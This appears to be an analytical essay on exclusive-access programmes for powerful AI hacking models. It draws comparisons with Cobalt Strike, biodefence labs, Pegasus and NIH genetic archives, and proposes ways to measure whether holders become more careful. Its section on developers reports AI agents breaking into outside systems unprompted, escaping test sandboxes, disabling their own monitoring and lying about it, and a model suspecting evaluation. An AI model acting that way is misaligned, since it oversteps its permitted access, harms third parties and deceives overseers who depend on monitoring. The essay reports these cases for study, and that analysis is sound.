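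The first public sign of the breach was a news story. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorised access", which suggests, but does not prove, that the company also learned of it from journalists.

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the security executive David Lindner says that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". The number of organisations with access is a poor measure of how exclusive that access is, because each organisation may admit many people. Suppose that 50 organisations each let 100 people use a model, and that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance a month of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in the first month is 39 percent. If each organisation admits only ten people, the chance is 5 percent.

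Exclusivity probably helped cause this breach, because the forum existed to gather information about unreleased models, and its members would have had no reason to hunt for a model that anyone could use. But the restriction also limited the damage. Only a few curious people got the model, and Anthropic could still shut them out, whereas open release would have given it to every criminal who wanted it.

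The risk of losing Glasswing membership offered little protection here, because no member let the outsiders in. A contractor's employee who shares access may risk being fired or prosecuted, but has no membership to lose. Anthropic's later rules on seats and devices apply to customers. A developer should hold its own contractors to rules at least as strict as those for its top access tier.

Makers of security-testing software have had this problem for longer. The American company Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, a program that imitates an intruder inside a network, to customers it has screened, but criminals use cracked copies. In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, obtained a court order to disrupt the servers behind these copies. Microsoft linked ransomware gangs using the cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over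 19 countries. Screening can also fail at the start: BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported in 2022 that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had set up fake American companies to buy licences for a rival tool, Brute Ratel.

In these cases, an attack usually revealed that restricted access had failed. Investigators found the tool in a victim's network and then tried to work out where the copy had come from. Licensed copies of Cobalt Strike carry a number tied to the customer, but people who crack the software can change that number.

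In June 2024, a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency targeted servers running unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool. It flagged 690 internet addresses, and 593 of them were offline by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Attacks may not have fallen as much, because Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that some attackers were moving to Sliver, a free tool that does a similar job.

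Releasing Cobalt Strike openly would have changed less than releasing Mythos openly, because criminals already had free tools such as Metasploit, which dates from 2003. Restriction still had some value. Google's security researchers found in 2022 that cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were usually at least one version behind.

Unlike a hosted model, Cobalt Strike runs on the customer's own machines. Fortra can refuse to renew a licence, but it can't switch off a cracked copy. A developer that gave a trusted holder a copy of a model's weights would be in Fortra's position, and a single leak would turn its exclusive programme into an open release.

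### Insiders with legitimate access

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had long worked on anthrax at the army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's care but was not enough on its own to establish their source.

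If the Justice Department was right, Ivins's good reputation was no protection. He had legitimate access and decades of experience, and in 2003 the Defense Department gave him one of its highest civilian awards. The alleged motive also challenges the expectation that holders with a stake in a programme will protect it, because Ivins's stake would have given him a reason to do harm. Investigators believed that he feared for the future of the anthrax vaccine programme, to which he had devoted much of his career, and that he expected an attack to revive it.

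The laboratory didn't act on warning signs about Ivins. An expert panel that reviewed his psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance.

Congress responded to the letters by tightening the rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to health. Laboratories that possess them must register, and each person with access must pass an FBI check for serious criminal convictions and similar problems. Ivins kept working at the laboratory for years under these rules, because a search for past crimes doesn't identify someone who has never been caught. Under stricter rules introduced in 2012, laboratories must now judge whether a person is suitable before allowing access to the most dangerous agents, and must keep reassessing people afterwards.

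These controls appear to have been expensive. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws, using research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a control. Select agent research produced fewer papers per million dollars of funding after the laws, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much. Researchers also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

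But the same study found more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions after 2002, and the concentration of research in a few laboratories that some had feared did not occur. Government funding had risen sharply after the letters. Some of that money presumably paid for secure buildings and training that produced no papers at first, so the rules are unlikely to account for the whole rise in cost. The result still gives the designer of an AI programme for biologists a reason to measure how much its conditions hinder legitimate research, which a list of prevented incidents would not show.

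An insider can also cause a failure without meaning harm. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that it could grow live anthrax from a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had shipped as dead. A Pentagon review found that Dugway had sent live spores to 86 laboratories over about twelve years. There were no known infections. Dugway had a right that very few institutions share, yet its tests for surviving spores were too weak to reveal that its method of killing them was unreliable. The Pentagon halted the shipments and reviewed procedures at all its laboratories that handled such material.

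Restricted access prevented neither failure, though it probably limited the number of dangerous people with access. In 1995, when the rules were looser, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post. Open access to anthrax would have let people like Harris obtain it, and people like Ivins would still have had it. It would also have made the letters harder to investigate, because few laboratories had the strain that the sender used.

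### Customers who pass the vetting and abuse the tool

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone and copies its contents. NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry must license the exports. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received suspicious text messages and sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which traced them to Pegasus. In 2019 WhatsApp found that attackers had used Pegasus against about 1,400 of its users. Citizen Lab identified more than 100 of the targets as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society.

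Identity checks could not have stopped this, because the customers were who they claimed to be. A government also has more reason than most customers to spy on dissidents, and its victims can rarely take it to court. Selling only to governments therefore kept out ordinary criminals but let in the holders most likely to commit this abuse.

NSO's own remedy was to expel customers. In a 2021 report, it said it had dropped five since 2016 after investigating misuse, losing more than $100 million in revenue. It also said that it could not see whom its customers were targeting and had to ask them for records when it investigated. Detection therefore depended mostly on the victims, who often did not know they were being watched. A provider that loses money whenever it expels a customer also has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. AI developers can see far more of what their customers do, but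 they face the same conflict of interest with large customers.

NSO then came under outside pressure. The American government put it on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2025 a jury ordered it to pay WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the damages to about $4 million but banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

Pegasus also shows how exclusivity can make a holder less responsible. The program works only while the flaws it uses stay unrepaired, so NSO and its customers benefit from keeping them secret from Apple and Google. When Citizen Lab sent Apple one of these attacks in September 2021, Apple released a fix within a week. A security firm with exclusive access to a powerful AI model could be similarly tempted to keep flaws secret if it sold attacks as well as repairs.

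Publishing Pegasus would have armed stalkers and criminals, at least until phone makers repaired the flaws it used. Telling the phone makers privately would have removed most of the danger without arming anyone. When a capability depends on particular flaws, private disclosure is usually better than exclusive sale or open release, so an access programme should set deadlines for holders to report the flaws they find.

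### Developers as holders

A developer has more access to its models than any customer does. It runs them before release, sometimes without safeguards, and nobody can remove it from its own access programme.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems without being told to. In the incident that caused the most alarm, many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) entered Hugging Face's platform for hosting open models without authorisation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* counted 19 published cases of misbehaving OpenAI agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

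In June, one of these agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A developer would have good grounds to remove a trusted-access customer that waited three months to report a similar breach.

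OpenAI's monitoring was also vulnerable. In October the company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. This matters for customers' programmes too, because the control effect is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it.

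Anthropic found similar incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests on 23 July and discovered that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. One model got into a live database. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

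By September Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner (Stan 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). These figures are little help in judging how rare such incidents are unless we also know how many of the transcripts gave a model both attack tools and a chance to get out. The shared partner is a more useful finding, because a customer or developer can check a partner's isolation before running anything.

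The remedies so far are partly technical and partly voluntary. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. The share in which the model used files or credentials from outside the environment fell from 39 percent for Mythos 5 to 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being evaluated, so its behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

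In September several companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

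The incentive condition helps to explain why developers need auditors. A developer can lose money in court or customers to a rival, but there is no provider above it to revoke its access. Developers therefore hold the most exclusive right in the system but have the weakest version of the incentive that is supposed to make exclusivity work.

Open release would not have kept these agents contained, and it would have let many more people run similar agents with worse isolation. But it might have revealed the problem sooner, because outside researchers could have tested the models for this behaviour. A developer can get some of that benefit by giving independent testers early access and reporting break-ins to the victims within days.

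### When officials choose the customers

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable was the public version and Mythos had some safeguards lifted for approved users. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

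The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over such a narrow bypass, new releases would stop across the industry. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

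Two weeks later the administration began to let access resume, a few customers at a time. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* describes them as approved by the administration. OpenAI made a weaker claim, quoted in Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. It said it had told the government, which had asked for a limited start, about the partners' participation. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

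Officials had reasons to act. Anthropic had itself warned about Mythos's hacking abilities, and OpenAI acknowledged that Sol could pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. Developers also earn money by releasing models, so leaving the decision entirely to them would be unwise. A government may also know things about foreign attackers that it cannot publish.

Critics objected on several grounds. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, reviewed the research behind the order and said he found no risk that other public models did not also pose. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to raise concerns. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access would undercut the president's strategy for staying ahead in AI (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out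 that an executive order earlier in June had stated that it did not create a licensing regime. The Center for American Progress argued that OpenAI's agreement was hardly voluntary after what had just happened to Anthropic.

The strictest limits did not last long. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Control over the most restricted models lasted longer. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that future releases would need government approval of each partner. A White House official denied this and said that the companies decided timing and scope.

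By 1 August the administration had finished a framework for reviewing new models but had not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration showed it to selected technology companies, few of them smaller or open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to release it. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing for "trusted partner" status, although nobody outside the administration seemed to know how to get it.

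That month the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report based on one by Politico. The institute did not get Mythos 5.1, which was then available only to American organisations, so the restriction excluded one of the world's best-funded independent testers as well as criminals.

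Some of this has since eased. The institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Organisations can now apply for that model under Anthropic's published conditions, although the government still helps review applicants for the highest tier.

None of these accounts includes evidence that a customer got onto a list through political connections. But Anthropic was suing the administration when the order arrived, which made it harder to trust that the reasons were purely technical, and outsiders could not check because the criteria were secret. The same weakness exists when a company decides who gets access. Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners itself, and CNBC noted that developers had often included major customers in such groups.

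Arbitrary decisions also weaken the incentive to be careful, because they encourage holders to spend money on lobbying. In the earlier example, it was worth 321 to a holder to cut its risk of losing access through no fault of its own from 10 percent a quarter to 2 percent. If that risk depends on how officials feel about the holder, it should be willing to spend up to 321 on lobbying that would reduce the risk by the same amount. Better login controls would not reduce this risk.

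The exclusivity of the 20-customer list was itself the failure, since any short list with secret criteria raises the same suspicion. Fable 5 differs because it was a public service, and the order could shut it down only because Anthropic hosted it. If the weights had been published, the order would have achieved nothing, which would have been good for users if the order was a mistake but dangerous otherwise. A hosted scheme can reduce the problem by publishing its criteria, giving written reasons for refusals and putting an end date on emergency restrictions.

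### Who notices first

In most of these cases the first public warning came from somebody other than the organisation in charge. For each case, the table also lists a check that might have revealed the problem sooner.

| Failure | Who raised the alarm | A check that could reveal it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders using Mythos Preview | Journalists with a source | Match every active user to a named, approved person, including at contractors |
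| Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike | Victims and the investigators they hired | Give each customer's copy several hidden marks, so that removing one isn't enough |
| Live anthrax shipments | A laboratory that received a sample | Have a second laboratory test each batch |
| Abuse of Pegasus | A target, and later WhatsApp | Let the public complain, and compare complaints with customers' logs |
| Claude models escaping from tests | Anthropic's staff, after a rival's disclosure | Raise an alert whenever a sealed test sends traffic outside |
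| Secret lists of approved customers | Companies and campaigners left out | Have an independent reviewer read the reasons for a sample of decisions |

The pattern may be partly misleading, because a breach that a provider stops within an hour seldom reaches the news. Even so, outsiders found problems here that had lasted for weeks or, at Dugway, for years. Many of these outsiders had no account with the provider, so they could not have used its customer support. An access programme therefore needs a public address for reporting misuse, staff who can compare a report with the logs the same day, and protection for a contractor's employee who wants to report a colleague.

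## Measuring whether access makes holders more careful

A provider can learn of particular failures through reports from the public, but to find out whether its holders are becoming more careful, it has to measure conduct in the same way among people with and without restricted access. AI companies have published very little data of this kind. The American government has published more about who breaks the rules of its genetic archives, and those records show that such data can easily be misleading.

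### Turning the four behaviours into rates

Each of the four behaviours that make up responsible use has a corresponding measure, but no single organisation has all the data.

| Behaviour | Measure | Who has the data | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Violations per 100 active holders a year, with blocked attempts counted separately | The provider has the prompts, and the holder has its clients' authorisations | Closer monitoring finds more violations |
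| Secured access | Stolen keys, shared logins and forgotten accounts per 100 seats | The provider sees logins, and the holder knows who has left | A borrowed login looks normal |
| Reporting | Share of known incidents and flaws that the holder reported on time | Providers and software maintainers receive the reports | Nobody knows how much went unreported |
| Follow-through | Share of confirmed serious flaws repaired within 30 or 90 days | The holder for its own code, maintainers for theirs | Repair depends on how many flaws turn up and who owns the code |

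The first measure counts only active holders because unused accounts cause no incidents. If half the members of a programme never log in, dividing the number of incidents by the total membership makes the active members look twice as careful as they are.

Recorded violations also depend on how hard the provider looks. Suppose 100 holders commit ten violations in one year and the provider catches 10 percent of them, so it records one. The next year the holders commit five, but better monitoring catches 40 percent, so the provider records two. The recorded rate has doubled although conduct has improved. A provider can avoid this by auditing a random sample of holders every quarter and checking the same things to the same depth each time. The results then stay comparable even if everyday monitoring changes.

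A rise in reports could also mean either more incidents or more honesty. One remedy is to create a known number of incidents. With the holders' general consent, a provider could place a harmless fake login key where each of 100 security teams ought to find it, then count how many teams report it within a day.

### What the Project Glasswing figures measure

In May 2026 Anthropic published two sets of results that are easy to confuse. The first came from its roughly 50 Glasswing partners, which searched mostly their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The second came from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

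In the open-source scan, Claude Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found 90.6 percent genuine and confirmed 62.4 percent as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, including some that nobody had yet checked, and knew of patches for 75.

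Schneier found it "weird" that so few flaws had patches and thought something was wrong with the data. Anthropic had given three explanations for the low number. It was still early in the 90 days that Anthropic's policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. Maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because of this.

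The November totals help to test these explanations. They cover flaws of every severity, so the right baseline is the May count for all severities, which Openwall (2026) quoted from Anthropic's public dashboard at the time. The November totals come from the same dashboard and include findings from Anthropic's other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
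| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, the 90-day window had ended for everything Anthropic had reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, 61 percent of the reports still had no known patch. The early date therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

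Some of the reports may not have needed a patch. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 without checking them first, because the maintainers wanted them quickly. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic sent him. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

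Anthropic's records also give different counts of fixed flaws. Besides the dashboard, it keeps a ledger that lists findings one by one. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws in September, when the dashboard showed 421. By November the ledger listed 217 and the dashboard 629. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

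Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates in the November ledger and questioned how Anthropic could still report that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were valid. Part of the explanation is that the dashboard counts a bug as valid even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The percentage therefore measures how often the models find real bugs, not how many of those bugs were new or worth repairing.

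Other programmes could copy one feature of the ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the code. If holders had to register a hash as soon as they found a flaw, outsiders could later see how long they took to report it. A holder that wanted to keep a flaw secret could still fail to register it.

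### Why output is different from care

None of these figures shows whether Glasswing made its members more careful. In the open-source scan, Anthropic searched for flaws and maintainers had to repair them, whether or not they belonged to the programme. The low patch rate is therefore mostly evidence about the maintainers' workload and the quality of the reports. The best measure of the holders' conduct would be the overall repair rate for the 10,000 flaws in the partners' own systems, but the update does not give it.

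Owning the code seems to matter more than having exclusive access to the model. Anthropic also sells a scanning product, Claude Security, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. It ran on a generally available model at the time, so these customers had no exclusive access, but they still patched far more flaws than the maintainers in the open-source scan did. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code.

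Security fixes have also increased well beyond Glasswing. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 in November 2026, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025, and Adobe fixed more than 110 flaws, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft had used Mythos, but better tools and a greater fear of attack would probably have led it to fix more flaws anyway.

A hypothetical company shows how output can rise while apparent care falls. Before joining a programme, it found 40 serious flaws a quarter and repaired 30 of them within a month. With the new model, it finds 400 and repairs 120 within a month. It repairs four times as many flaws, but the share it repairs on time has fallen from 75 to 30 percent. The company may not have become careless, because its engineers now have ten times as many flaws to deal with. To judge its care, we would need to know whether it hired more engineers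 and whether it repaired the most dangerous flaws first.

Repair times should also be read with caution. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 14 percent of those reported. The average leaves out the slowest cases because they are still unpatched. A better method is to track the flaws reported each month and publish the share patched after 30, 90 and 180 days.

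The number of reports can also change because the rules on sharing them change. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* notes that Anthropic began letting partners share findings more widely, including with regulators and maintainers. Partners might well have sent more reports after that without becoming any more careful.

### Violations in a restricted genetic archive

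The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which contains genetic and health data from research volunteers. Researchers apply to a committee for permission to use particular data for a stated purpose. They must report any violation to NIH within 24 hours of finding it.

By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and dealt with 38 violations, or about 0.1 percent, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes each case. In 20 of them, NIH itself or the scientists who supplied the data made the mistake. The other 18 were breaches or security weaknesses on the part of approved users or their institutions.

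| What happened on the holder's side | Cases | NIH's response |
|---|---|---|
| Research outside the approved request | 7 | Suspension for three or six months in every case |
| Improper sharing or storage, or a security weakness | 6 | Suspension for one to six months in four cases |
| Results submitted, presented or published too early | 4 | Suspension for six months in three cases |
| Data downloaded at a new institution without a new request | 1 | Warning |

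In at least five of the 18 cases, someone on the holder's side revealed the problem. One was a trainee who contacted NIH to ask how to credit the data and learned that it was too early to present the results. For most of the other cases, the summary doesn't record how NIH found out.

One researcher told NIH that their own work had gone beyond its approved purpose and received a three-month suspension, the same penalty as four others whose research had gone outside their requests. This gives holders little reason to report themselves. If NIH would otherwise discover a breach 5 percent of the time, reporting it makes a suspension certain, while staying silent carries a 5 percent chance of one. NIH later became more lenient. Congress's watchdog, GAO, found in *Human Genomic Data* (2025) that for violations from July 2018 to May 2024, NIH often imposed no penalty on researchers who identified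 a problem themselves and quickly corrected it.

GAO counted 40 confirmed violations across NIH's genetic archives in that period. The most common violation, with ten cases, was failing to cite the database in a publication, which GAO did not regard as a security or data-management violation. Seven cases involved research outside the approved request, and another seven involved security breaches. NIH learned of the violations from annual reviews, self-reports and whistleblowers. It imposed penalties in eight cases and was still investigating nine in September 2024.

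The recorded rate rose from about three and a half violations a year to nearly seven, but the second count covers more archives and includes the missing citations, so the rise doesn't show that researchers became less careful.

Both counts are also minimums, because NIH did not routinely check whether users had encrypted the data or secured their servers. It investigated only when it had reason to suspect a problem. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls* (2019) had already found that NIH did not verify that foreign researchers had completed security training. We don't know what share of holder breaches NIH noticed, but if it noticed one in twenty before 2018, the true number was about 360, still less than 1 percent of approved requests.

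Such records can miss misuse, as in one case that came to light through publication. McIntire (2026) reports in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* that NIH gave the management professor Bryan Pesta access to children's data for a study of sex differences in brain size. In 2019 Pesta and three co-authors used the data in a paper on race and intelligence. NIH began an investigation, but about a year into it approved Pesta's request for data from a second study of children, the ABCD Study. In 2021 NIH suspended him for three years, its heaviest penalty until then.

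Pesta denies misleading NIH. The ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* points out that he published no articles using the study's data, although someone he had improperly shared the data with posted material that used it. The 2019 paper alerted other scientists because it was public. A collaborator of Pesta's had said in an email that analyses they never published would still be useful to them, and NIH would have had little chance of noticing that unpublished work.

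NIH has since required its restricted archives to log and audit use and to verify researchers' identities, with full implementation beginning in February 2026. Recorded violations may well rise as a result, but the first such rise would not show that conduct had worsened.

### Programmes that stop counting at admission

AI companies' research programmes publish even less. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing. Seven reported no measure of use or results, although some reported how many awards they had made. One of the other three gave figures for scientists' use of ChatGPT in general, not for what its own members did.

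The seven include Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, the one in the sample most like the security programmes. Most of the others hand out credits, seats or computing time, so they are a weaker guide to schemes that relax safeguards. Lavinda used public documents, and providers may keep better figures privately. The study relied on two AI-assisted readings of those documents, which reached the same total of seven but did not classify every programme the same way.

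Lavinda proposes that programmes publish the share of awards that lead to real use, how long that takes and whether the work is still active after, for example, 90 days. These figures would provide the count of active holders needed to calculate any violation rate, but they would not measure how careful those holders are.

### How many holders a comparison needs

Serious incidents are rare, so even complete records may reveal little about how often they occur. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners after Anthropic expanded it in June. If each partner has a yearly risk *r* of a serious incident, the chance that all 200 go a year without one is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 1.5 percent, so a year with no incidents is still compatible with a risk that high. If the provider notices only half of all incidents, a year with none recorded is compatible with a risk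 of about 3 percent.

Comparing two groups is harder. If a share *p*₁ of ordinary users and a share *p*₂ of exclusive holders have an incident, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The table shows what it takes to detect a halving.

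| Ordinary users | Exclusive holders | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 |

A provider can't solve this problem by counting every employee, because colleagues share managers and habits and so tend to behave similarly. If the correlation between colleagues' behavior is only 0.05, 75 people in one firm provide about as much information as 16 unrelated people.

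A study of a few hundred organisations can practically compare only the most common lapses. A late repair or a former employee's forgotten account is much less serious than a leaked model, but it happens often enough to compare. The study must then assume that whatever makes a holder careful about small duties also makes it careful about large ones. This assumption is plausible for negligence but not for someone who behaves well in order to get a dangerous tool.

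### Randomising who goes first

If a provider has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it can vet them all and then admit them in random order. Those admitted first and those still waiting will have passed the same checks, so any later difference between them is not a selection effect.

The study needs an outcome it can measure in both groups. Applicants still waiting can't misuse a model they don't have, but both groups can use the provider's ordinary model under the same monitoring, so the study can compare how often they misuse that one. Auditors can also check how quickly each organisation repairs serious flaws known before the draw, and whether it removes old accounts. With the invented incident rates from the beginning, such a study might find the following.

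| Group | Attempted violations per 1,000 a year | Violations that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, before vetting | 60 | 60 |
| Vetted applicants who are still waiting | 20 | 20 |
| Admitted holders | 10 | 5 |

Vetting accounts for the fall from 60 to 20, admission's effect on the holders' conduct accounts for the fall from 20 to 10, and blocking accounts for the rest. If the provider also watches admitted holders more closely, some of the fall from 20 to 10 is a control effect. Monitoring must therefore be equal for both groups, and both must know that it is.

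Admission also brings a better tool, which could speed up repairs. To avoid this problem, the provider could hold a second draw among the admitted holders and promise only half of them each new model three months before its general release, for the next two years. Both halves would have the same model and monitoring today, and only the future value of access would differ. If the half with the promise took more care, that would be a stewardship effect.

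The result could also show whether a stewardship effect came from fear of losing access or from norms. Fear should make a holder more careful only about duties it thinks the provider can check, while norms should also make it more careful about other duties, such as storing attack code safely on its own machines. An audit of both kinds of duty would distinguish the two causes, provided that holders agreed in advance to a later inspection without knowing what it would cover.

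Applicants may behave more carefully than usual while they wait, which would make admission look less effective than it is. The provider can reduce this bias by fixing the dates in advance and telling everyone that conduct won't change their place. An organisation also remains exposed to attack while it waits, so a lottery is ethically defensible only if the provider can't admit everyone at once.

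The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June would have been almost enough for such a study. If Anthropic had split them into two groups of 75, it would have had nearly an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 20 percent in the share of organisations that missed a repair deadline.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a line

Many programmes can't assign access by lottery but do have an eligibility cutoff. Suppose applicants need 70 points on a security assessment. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are probably much alike, but only those with 71 get access. If late repairs drop sharply at 70 points instead of declining gradually as scores rise, access is the likely reason.

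In practice a line seldom decides everything. Anthropic's one-year registration rule for small testing firms, for example, has exceptions. Suppose that 20 percent of firms just under a year old have access, compared with 70 percent of those just over. If the share with late repairs falls from 40 to 30 percent at the same point, the estimated effect of access is

(30 − 40)/(0.7 − 0.2) = −20 percentage points.

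The division is necessary because the line changed access for only half the firms. The estimate applies to those firms and assumes that turning one year old affects repairs only through access.

Applicants can bias the comparison by reapplying until they pass the threshold, so a researcher should use each applicant's first score and check for a suspicious cluster just above the threshold. The method also doesn't measure how access affects applicants who score far from the threshold. Most applicants do, so it needs more of them than a lottery does.

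This comparison removes most of the selection effect but does not separate the effects of control and stewardship, because closer monitoring and the valuable right begin on the same day. Separating them requires monitoring the ordinary model equally on both sides of the line.

### Changing the conditions at different times

The third test follows existing holders while the provider changes one condition at a time. The provider could start quarterly audits for group A in January and for group B in April, and measure late repairs in both groups with a separate check that stays the same throughout. Suppose the share of late repairs falls from 30 to 20 percent in group A between December and March, and from 32 to 29 percent in group B. Without audits, group A's share would probably also have fallen by about 3 points, so the estimated effect of the audits is a fall of 10 − 3 = 7 points.

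Each group keeps the same members, so selection can't explain the change as long as few leave. If only monitoring changes, the result measures control. To measure stewardship, the provider must keep monitoring constant and change the value of access.

A rival can change the value of restricted access by releasing an equally good open model. Every holder then loses exclusivity on the same day, but security firms that sell audits lose more than power companies that only repair their own systems. If fear of losing a valuable right keeps holders careful, the security firms should become less careful relative to the power companies. A researcher would first have to check that carefulness in the two groups had followed similar trends before the release.

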